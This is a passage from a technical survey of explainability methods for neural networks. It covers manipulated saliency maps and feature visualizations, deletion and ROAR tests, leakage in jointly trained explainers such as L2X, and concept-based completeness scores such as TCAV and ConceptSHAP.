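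The networks could have changed more than these accuracy figures might suggest. A drop of 3.1 points for one version of ResNet50 means that at least 3.1% of its answers changed, and more could have changed if new mistakes replaced old ones. The networks could also have started to rely on the frames, in which case the maps would have been right.

Heo and colleagues tested this possibility on one altered version of DenseNet121, in which Grad-CAM no longer highlighted the most important areas. They disturbed parts of 10,000 photographs one after another and measured how much the output of each network fell. When they followed the order given by the original network's map, the outputs of the original and altered networks fell almost identically. When they used the altered network's map, both outputs fell less than with a random order. The altered network apparently still relied on the same regions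 as the original, although Grad-CAM highlighted others.

This counts against Grad-CAM, even though it passed the randomization test. But the evidence comes from one version of one network, and disturbed photographs raise the usual problem of unfamiliar inputs. The evidence also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which describes slopes instead of regions. Further training can change a score's slope between the training images while barely changing the score on those images, and a gradient map should then change.

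### What a unit responds to most

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, similarly manipulated feature visualization, which explains a unit by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible. They altered Inception-V1 so that its units reacted normally to photographs but differently to the synthetic images generated along the way. The visualizations of the last layer then showed unrelated classes, or any pattern the researchers wanted, such as the Mona Lisa. Top-1 accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7% and top-5 accuracy from 88.9% to 88.3%. In a ResNet-50, a different alteration made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing accuracy.

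The new pictures are correct in the narrow sense that they strongly activate the altered units. But they don't show how those units respond to photographs, which are the only inputs used to measure ImageNet accuracy. An auditor who relied on visualizations of a network supplied by someone else could completely miss its real behaviour.

To find out whether ordinary networks have the same problem, Geirhos and colleagues fed class visualizations back into an unaltered Inception-V1. At each layer, they compared the activations with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, and their similarity to the photographs rose only in the last third.

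This result is more damaging than those from the altered networks because nobody had tampered with the model. A visualization of a cat could have unusual colours or textures, but the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, should respond to it more as they do to a photograph of a cat than to one of a pizza. The test covers only visualizations of the final layer, so it reveals little about the curve detectors in the early layers, for which Cammarata and colleagues also had evidence from photographs and drawn curves.

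Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the strongest and weakest inputs of a unit can't, in general, reveal its response to other inputs. Even very simple functions show why. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and compare

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad h(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

Both $f$ and $h$ have their minimum, 0, at $(0,0)$ and their maximum, 1, at $(1,1)$, so a perfect visualization would be the same for both. At $(1,0)$, however, $f$ is 0.9 and $h$ is 0.1. For broader classes of functions, including neural networks, they prove that no way of reading the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between the minimum and maximum. This worst-case result doesn't show that visualizations usually mislead, so the measurements on the unaltered network matter.

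### Models trained separately

Maps can conflict even when nobody has tampered with the model. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained models to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, using 1,367 images with ratings from 25 people. They froze the weights of six pretrained image networks and trained only a small predictor on top of each, ten times per network. Barlow Twins in the table is a ResNet whose original training used no labels.

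| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Remaining correlation after accounting for image quality | Grad-CAM agreement among the ten copies | LIME agreement among the ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
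| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Copies of the same network mostly gave similar maps, but different networks did not. Average agreement between different networks was low to moderate for Grad-CAM and low for LIME. For a third method, which masks small squares around every pixel, average agreement was near zero except between the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35. Agreement was much higher for some individual images, with correlations above 0.5 even for masking.

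The frozen layers gave all ten copies of a network the same feature maps, so their Grad-CAM maps could differ only in how they weighted them. This makes the high agreement within a network less impressive. Different networks seem to use different information, so the low agreement between them isn't necessarily a failure of the explanation methods. People's ratings of authenticity and quality were strongly correlated (0.84), and the VGG models predicted authenticity almost entirely through quality. A faithful map of a VGG model should therefore differ from a faithful map of a model that also detects something specific to authenticity.

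Two models with similar scores do not necessarily make similar predictions. If their predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.62 and 0.63, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from about −0.22 to 1. Averaging the predictions of all 60 models raised the correlation with the ratings to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best network on the same test images. This gain suggests that the networks made partly different mistakes.

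The same networks agreed more under Grad-CAM than under masking, probably in part because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which makes correlation easier. The researchers also used a single copy of each network for masking but averaged over ten copies for Grad-CAM. LIME's linear model reproduced the predictions only moderately well, with average $R^2$ values between about 0.44 and 0.60, so some of the disagreement under LIME may come from errors in the explanations.

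Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are weak evidence about the cues people use. Their results support this conclusion whether or not the maps are faithful, since six faithful maps of six different models would still not show which cues people use. The study is inconclusive about fidelity. It shows that predictive success doesn't determine what a model computes, but showing that the explanation methods are at fault would require testing each map against the behaviour of its own model.

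## Scoring an explanation by the accuracy left after removing or keeping features

The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores in the film-review example come from removing or keeping the words an explanation highlights. Researchers test saliency maps in the same two ways and score each map by the classifier's remaining accuracy or confidence.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test sorts the pixels of an image by their scores, replaces them in that order with a neutral value such as the dataset's average colour, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map is right about which pixels matter, the probability should fall quickly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give a common summary of the resulting curve, the area over the perturbation curve:

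$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big) \right\rangle.$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. Suppose following one map's order lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, while following another's lowers it to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The first map scores higher, with an AOPC of 0.45 compared with about 0.28, even though both end at a probability of 0.2.

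Researchers also run the test by removing the least important pixels first. If the map is good, the probability should then stay high for as long as possible. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly if the map is good.

The probability may fall only because the altered image is unfamiliar, as with the grey rectangle painted over the cow. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so missing information accounts for at most about 13 of the 76 points lost.

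*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) removes at most 15% of the pixels, to limit the effect of images unlike those the model was trained on. This makes the result more trustworthy, but it tests only the pixels at one end of the ranking.

### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues used retraining to build a different removal test, called ROAR (remove and retrain). It has four steps:

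1. Train a classifier and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method scores. The new network's images contain average-coloured pixels throughout its training, so the pixels themselves should no longer cause errors.

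Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 rather than Inception-V3, on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. Neither ranking depends on the classifier, so any useful explanation method should beat both.

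| Ranking used to remove 90% of the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| IG | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

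The gradient, IG and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on Birdsnap, where the new networks still reached 65.0% accuracy without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest. Two variants of SmoothGrad did best. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across them.

Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods were worse than random at every share removed, but their figures contain small exceptions. With 10% removed, Guided Backpropagation beat the random ranking on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

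The signs of the scores explain part of the failure. The basic methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, and the ranking ran from the most positive score to the most negative. Removing the top 90% therefore left the pixels with the most negative scores, which can be just as important to the network. Squaring the scores before ranking fixes this, but it made all three methods only slightly better than random, which is still a poor result for methods with full access to the weights.

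A later experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, supports the same conclusion. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that removing the pixels selected by IG, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP didn't lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

ROAR requires many training runs. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 damaged datasets, some of them for a variant that keeps the top pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three runs each. Those 120 runs were too many for ImageNet, so the test used CIFAR-10.

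### The retrained network is a different network

Suppose every photograph of a cow in a dataset shows grass and no other photograph does. The cow or the grass alone is then enough for perfect accuracy. If a classifier uses only the grass, a faithful map ranks the grass first and gives the cow and the sky a score of zero. When we remove the grass and retrain, the new network learns to recognize cows and is still perfect, so ROAR scores the faithful map no higher than a map that highlights the sky. A false map that ranks both the grass and the cow at the top gets a better score, because removing both leaves the new network without a useful feature to learn.

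Hooker and colleagues discuss this redundancy and test several levels of removal, expecting accuracy to fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. But the faithful map in the example doesn't rank the cow above the sky, so the fall may come very late. They also accept that ROAR fails for a simple decision rule that uses only one of two interchangeable features, unless the explanation is recomputed after each retraining. They consider recomputing unnecessary for deep networks because all features can contribute to the output, but the grass classifier didn't use the cow even though it could have.

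ROAR can also penalize a faithful explanation of an inaccurate model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove a theorem for inputs of two random bits, where the label equals the first bit. If a model relies on the second bit, a faithful map ranks that bit highest, but a network retrained without it can still predict the label from the first bit. A fixed map that always ranks the first bit highest gets a perfect ROAR score for every model, even though it contains no information about any of them.

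Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial dataset, but a closer look at it supports the objection. Each example has 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $a$ is zero except for the first four features, so the other twelve contain no information about the label. All 16 features share the random noise $\eta$, in proportions given by $d$, and $\epsilon$ is a little separate noise. When the researchers removed the twelve uninformative features first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, it didn't fall until they reached the informative ones. They conclude that the test without retraining gives a misleading result.

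But the linear model needs the uninformative features to cancel the shared noise. In a smaller example, let $x_1 = z + 10\eta$ and $x_2 = 10\eta$, where $z$ and $\eta$ are independent standard normal variables. The best linear model computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$. If we replace $x_2$ with its average of zero, the model's output becomes $z + 10\eta$, which has the same sign as $z$ only about 53% of the time. A faithful explanation should therefore give $x_2$ a high score, which is consistent with the result of the deletion test without retraining.

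In the 16-feature dataset, a retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another, so it doesn't need the other twelve. ROAR's result is therefore correct for the data but wrong for the original model. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their benchmark for this reason, arguing that it can assess only how informative a feature is in the data, not how important it is to a particular model. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly distinguishes deletion tests, which measure one particular model, from ROAR, which measures a series of retrained models and reveals more about the dataset.

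### The shape of the removed area

The pattern of missing pixels affects the ROAR score too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, in its 2026 version, compares two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were removed individually at random, and 28% when the missing half was a single, randomly placed rectangle. With 90% missing, the figures were 62% and 5%, respectively. The scattered pixels that remain after individual removal still give a coarse view of the whole photograph, while a missing rectangle may hide the entire bird.

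A method that highlights compact areas therefore has a large advantage unrelated to the model. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad lead in the table.

Song and colleagues then blurred maps from several methods, without using the image or the network, and ran ROAR again. Blurring can't add information about the model, because processing a signal can't add information about its source (the data processing inequality). Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that replaces each value in the map with the highest one nearby improved it in 74. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports the same effect for one method, whose score became similar to Grad-CAM's after smoothing.

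The blurred maps aren't necessarily less faithful. A noisy map may contain information that a pixel-by-pixel ranking doesn't use, and averaging neighbouring scores may show more clearly which region matters. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias because they contain no information about a model.

The advantage of compact areas can reverse when the test keeps pixels instead of removing them. In this variant of ROAR, higher accuracy is better. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels on ImageNet, accuracy was 53.4% with VarGrad's selection, 63.6% with random pixels and 70.4% with IG's selection. In the ImageNet removal test, by contrast, VarGrad was the best method and IG did worse than random pixels. Hooker and colleagues treat the keeping variant as a weak test because most methods have similar scores.

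The positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the class, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned. If a map highlights a cow precisely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey patch in the shape of a cow, which a new network can learn to recognize. The network's accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the map a poor score even though it located the cow precisely.

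### Do the rankings agree?

Tomsett and colleagues checked the reliability of deletion tests that don't retrain the model. They left out ROAR because it takes a lot of computation and can't score an individual map. They trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy, then applied four explanation methods and an edge detector to all 10,000 test images. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

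Gradient times input came first when removed pixels were filled with the average colour, and SHAP came first when they were filled with random colours. When the researchers removed the least important pixels first, gradient times input came last and the edge detector was among the best. Edge detectors give low scores to uniform areas such as sky, and painting over these areas destroys little information. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour, however, leaves the edge visible with a different contrast.

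They also asked whether different images give the same ranking of methods, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than by chance. Researchers often treat a value below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose consistently poor results had made the rankings look more stable.

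A low alpha could mean that different methods really are best for different images, so it doesn't prove that the test is bad. But it does make an average over thousands of images a poor guide to which map to trust for the next one. The effect of the fill colour is stronger evidence of a flaw in the test, because the network and the maps stayed the same. Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. Gevaert and colleagues later confirmed on eight datasets that different scores seem to measure different properties, and that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold for another.

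Several groups have tried to fix the tests. Rong and colleagues found that the shape of the missing area can reveal the label, so in 2022 they proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which removes pixels in a way that reduces this effect. It doesn't solve the problem with compact areas, however. Song and colleagues found that the two kinds of blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues presented F-Fidelity, which also addresses the confusion between important features and unfamiliar inputs.

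Another fix is to train the classifier differently before the test. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on both ordinary photographs and masked or blurred ones. In some versions, they also added small adversarial changes to the images or used a loss function that discourages overconfidence. They report significant improvements in Krippendorff's alpha, depending on the score, the dataset and the explanation methods.

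Training on masked images helps deletion tests meet the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues, because the altered inputs then resemble the training data. But as with the smoothed networks, the results may not apply to an ordinary Inception-V3.

### Keeping ten words of a review

Keeping tests are common for text, where a few words can make a readable explanation. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, train a neural network to choose the words. Their method, L2X, has a selector, which scores every word in a review and keeps the top $k$, and a predictor, which receives only the kept words and tries to reproduce the classifier's output. L2X trains both together to maximize

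$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y P_m(y \mid x)\,\log g(x_S, y)\right],$$

where $P_m(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$, $x_S$ is the review with all but the selected words set to zero, and $g$ is the predictor's probability. Raising this value raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the kept words and the classifier's answer, which is the amount by which knowing the words reduces uncertainty about the answer. A hard choice of words has no useful gradient, so L2X uses a smooth approximation during training. Afterwards, it explains a review in one pass, while LIME needs thousands of evaluations of the classifier.

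Chen and colleagues tested L2X on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews averaging 231 words. The classifier was a CNN with 90% test accuracy. It had one layer of 250 filters, each covering three words, followed by max pooling and a hidden layer. L2X kept ten words per review, and the researchers ran the original CNN on those words with zeros in place of all the others. The CNN's prediction stayed the same for over 90% of the reviews, a share that Chen and colleagues call post-hoc accuracy. This measure compares the new prediction with the CNN's first prediction instead of the true label, so an explanation can succeed even on reviews the CNN misclassified.

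They also showed the ten words to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who guessed whether each of 500 reviews was positive or negative. Their guesses matched the CNN's prediction 84.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues compare this with 83.3% for people who read whole reviews in an earlier study and conclude that the words help people understand the model. But people can guess the prediction from any words that express an opinion, including words that did not affect it.

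A later test shows how much such figures depend on how undecided answers are scored. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), 30 students judged 50 IMDB reviews from ten words each. They were right 83.0% of the time with L2X, 84.1% with LIME and 90.1% with AIM, the paper's own method. These figures exclude reviews the students couldn't decide on, which made up 12.2% for L2X, 19.2% for LIME and 8.4% for AIM. Counting those reviews as failures lowers the scores to roughly 73%, 68% and 83%, which puts L2X ahead of LIME.

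### When the selection contains the answer

Joint training creates a loophole. For example, a selector could keep only the first word of a review if the classifier predicts positive and only the second if it predicts negative.

| Review | Classifier's verdict | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| "The acting is superb" | Positive | The \_ \_ \_ |
| "This film bored me" | Negative | \_ film \_ \_ |

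A predictor trained on these selections only has to check which position is filled to reproduce the classification every time, although "The" and "film" explain nothing. The selector has already classified the full review and encoded the result in its selection. This failure is called leakage because the predictor gets the answer from which words were selected instead of from their meaning.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that joint training can favour such codes. The best possible solution keeps at most one feature per input if the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training objective penalizes every additional feature. With ten digits and 784 pixels, for example, the selector can reserve one pixel position for each digit. Even when the label is uncertain, the many possible combinations of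 kept features can encode different probabilities.

L2X learned such a code in practice. Jethani and colleagues trained it on the MNIST digits and let it keep only one pixel per image. Its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.8% accuracy of a network that received every pixel.

The position code in the example wouldn't work for L2X on film reviews, because its predictor averages the word vectors and so loses their order. The selector could still use a code based on word identity, such as keeping "the" for positive reviews and "a" for negative ones. But Chen and colleagues calculated post-hoc accuracy with the original CNN, which had never trained with the selector and so couldn't have learned an arbitrary code from it. Their figure of over 90% is therefore better evidence than the predictor's own accuracy would have been. It is still imperfect evidence, because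 the CNN didn't train on reviews with most of the words missing.

Training a new network on the selections would make these inputs familiar but bring back leakage, because the new network could learn the code. Jethani and colleagues criticize ROAR for this. Leakage is also a danger when researchers train a predictor to recover a model's accuracy from its concept scores, which the next section covers.

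Joint training can also produce explanations that omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a blood test for heart damage is abnormal, a heart scan predicts the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can keep the scan for the first group and the X-ray for the second. The predictor can then distinguish the groups by whether it receives the scan or the X-ray, so the selector can omit the blood test even though it matters for every patient. On three artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

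### Random masks and their limits

The remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose is to train the evaluator without the selector. For every training example, a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, so the pattern of missing features contains no information about the label. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\big],$$

where $r$ is the list of coin flips, $m(x,r)$ is the input with the other features masked, and $q$ is the probability that EVAL-X gives to the label. In the film example, EVAL-X would learn how often a review is positive if its second word is "film". The answer is probably close to half, so the code fails.

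REAL-X, their explanation method, uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, while its selector learns to choose features that help this predictor. The table shows their MNIST results, including those for INVASE, another method that trains its selector and predictor together.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
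| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

Under EVAL-X, accuracy from the single pixels L2X selects is hardly better than guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays with either an enlarged or a normal heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, where chance is about 50%. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' selections for 50 X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57. Their ranking measures whether the selected areas would be enough for a doctor, which is closer to plausibility than to fidelity.

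EVAL-X would give the correct probabilities for any selection if training were perfect, but Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult to achieve. One difficulty is that the coin flips keep an average of 392 pixels in a 784-pixel image, with a standard deviation of 14, so EVAL-X will practically never be trained on an image with only one pixel kept. The 11.4% may therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar input, which is also the problem with deletion tests. The conclusion about L2X is still right, because one pixel can't identify a digit, but a low score for ten words from a 231-word review would be harder to interpret.

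REAL-X also selects some irrelevant features, because its predictor has to predict from randomly selected features. On the artificial datasets, between 3% and 11% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE and 19% to 22% for L2X.

EVAL-X also has a more basic limit. Jethani and colleagues trained it to predict the true labels, so it measures how much the selected features reveal about the label, which may differ from what a particular classifier uses. They note that the same framework can explain a trained model if its outputs replace the labels, but an explanation can still score well by selecting features the model doesn't use. Suppose a review contains "superb", "dull" and the rating "3/10", and the classifier relies only on the rating. A selector that can predict the negative verdict can keep "dull" and leave out "superb". Negative reviews often contain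 "dull", so the evaluator predicts the right verdict and gives the explanation a good score, even though the classifier never used that word.

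## Concept completeness on Inception-V3 and a film-review CNN

A keeping test runs a classifier on only the words that an explanation selects. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) test concepts similarly in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They reduce a network's activations to a few concept scores, rebuild the activations from those scores, and measure how much of the network's accuracy remains. Their testbeds include Inception-V3 and a CNN that classifies film reviews, each with a test accuracy of 0.9. Yeh and coauthor Ravikumar had also helped propose the infidelity measure.

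### Scoring one concept at a time

The completeness score responds to a gap in two earlier methods, TCAV and ACE. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, scores a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, get the concept vector $v$ from a linear classifier that separates the user's photographs of the concept from random ones by their activations in one layer. (This is Been Kim, not the author of the text CNN.) The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side. If $h_k$ computes the score of class $k$ from the activations $a$, the network's sensitivity to the concept is

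$$\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v,$$

the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move in the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which this number is positive.

Any two sets of photographs produce some vector, even if neither shows a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test removed it. The concepts that remained on GoogLeNet or Inception-V3 included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and an undesirable association, "female" for aprons.

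The 2017 TCAV paper also describes a test on networks whose behaviour could be checked. The researchers printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Accuracy on photographs without captions indicated how much each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched this accuracy. Fifty people then looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write that people were almost always right with TCAV scores, but the 2017 paper describes showing participants only saliency maps.

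TCAV counts only the sign of the sensitivity. A concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1.0, the same as a concept that accounts for most of the zebra score. So ten concepts with high TCAV scores could together explain very little.

ACE, or automated concept-based explanation, finds concepts without a user having to supply them. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied it to 100 ImageNet classes on Inception-V3. They cut 50 photographs of each class into segments at three resolutions, enlarged each segment to full size and ran it through the network. Segments with similar activations in a late layer formed a concept, and TCAV ranked the concepts by importance. For police vans, the lettering mattered but the asphalt didn't. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the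 ball, and 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked contained a jersey.

Ghorbani and colleagues did test whether their concepts were enough for classification. On 1,000 validation photographs, restoring the top five concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. They also scattered segments of a class's top four concepts over a blank image. For 20 classes, Inception-V3 assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. This result is striking, but the collages are even less like training photographs than photographs with a grey patch are.

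Concepts can also matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with the XOR function, which returns 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1. Suppose the bits are independent coin flips and each bit is a concept. Someone who knows all the bits can predict the output perfectly, but if even one is missing, they can only guess.

TCAV can miss such concepts. For two bits, the smooth function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ equals XOR, and its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - 2x_2$. XOR is 1 at $(1,0)$, where the derivative is 1, and at $(0,1)$, where it is −1. The TCAV score of $x_1$ is therefore 0.5, which counts as no relation in the significance test.

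### From concept scores back to activations

To score a whole set of concepts, Yeh and colleagues split the network into a part $\Phi$, which computes the activations of a chosen layer, and a part $h$, which computes the class probabilities from them. In a convolutional layer, each grid position has its own activation vector. The procedure for an input $x$ is:

1. Run $\Phi$ and rescale the activation vector at each position to length 1.
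2. Take the dot product of each position's vector with each of the $m$ concept vectors. Set values below a threshold $\beta$ to zero and rescale the rest. The results for all positions are the concept scores $v_c(x)$.
3. Use a trained mapping $g$ to turn the concept scores back into activations.
4. Run $h$, with its original weights, on the rebuilt activations.

The completeness score compares the accuracy of this detour with the accuracy of the original model $f$, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, $a_r$, from both:

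$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}.$$

Here $y$ is the label, and $\sup_g$ means the best result any mapping $g$ can achieve. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units as $g$. In the XOR example, the full set of bits scores 1 and any smaller set scores 0.

They use $h$ instead of training a new classifier on the concept scores because this takes less computation and, in their view, takes the model's own weights into account. With a flexible enough $g$, however, $h$ places almost no constraint on the result. If each class has at least one activation pattern that $h$ assigns to it, $g$ can work out the class from the concept scores and output the stored pattern for that class, which $h$ then maps back to a label. The 2022 chapter in effect describes the numerator this way,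 as the accuracy of the best possible classifier that receives only the concept scores. The numerator therefore measures how much the concept scores reveal about the label, regardless of how the rest of the network uses them.

### Learning the vectors and dividing the credit

Yeh and colleagues don't start from labelled concepts. They train the concept vectors and $g$ together to raise the log probability of the correct label, plus a regularizer that favours interpretable concepts:

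$$R(c) = \lambda_1 \frac{1}{mK}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{a \in T_k} a\cdot c_k \;-\; \lambda_2\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq k} c_j\cdot c_k.$$

$T_k$ contains the $K$ image patches or text fragments whose activations $a$ are closest to the concept vector $c_k$. The $\lambda_1$ term favours concept vectors with very close neighbours, so that people can see what the neighbours have in common. The $\lambda_2$ term penalizes similarity between concepts. Neither term guarantees that people will recognize the concept, because patches can be close in activation space without looking alike.

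ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness score among the concepts with the Shapley value, the same rule that SHAP uses for input features. For concept $i$ in a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, its share is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

For two-bit XOR, each bit alone scores 0 and both together score 1, so ConceptSHAP assigns each bit 0.5. It therefore credits concepts that TCAV misses. But two interchangeable concepts also get 0.5 each if either alone is enough for a score of 1. The values alone don't show whether removing one concept would lower the score to 0 or leave it at 1.

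### Known shapes, animals and film reviews

The experiment with the clearest reference answer uses artificial images. Each of 15 shapes appears in an image with probability one half, in a random colour and place. A CNN has to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depend only on the first five shapes. For example, one label is the XOR of shapes 2 and 3. Each explanation method has to find five concepts.

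Yeh and colleagues compared their method with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, with k-means clustering and with two versions of ACE. Twenty graduate students who knew some machine learning looked at the ten nearest patches for each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each student saw the results of two of the five methods, so eight students judged each method. The alignment score in the table measures how well the vectors separate patches with and without the relevant shapes.

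| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| ACE with superpixel segments | 2.75 | – |
| ACE with square patches | 3.0 | 0.741 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 0.864 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 0.876 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The new method found every relevant shape, and all eight students recognized them. This is good evidence that the search works when the relevant concepts are few, distinct and visible. The competing methods were at a disadvantage, though, because none of them uses the labels to choose its vectors as the new method does. ACE does rank its clusters with TCAV, but TCAV handles XOR badly.

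For Inception-V3, Yeh and colleagues used Animals with Attributes, with 26,905 photographs for training and 2,965 for evaluation, across 50 animal classes. They learned 70 concepts and removed near-duplicates, which left 53. Their method had the highest completeness of those compared, and a variant trained without the completeness term scored much lower. Because their method was trained to maximize completeness, the comparison mainly confirms that the training worked.

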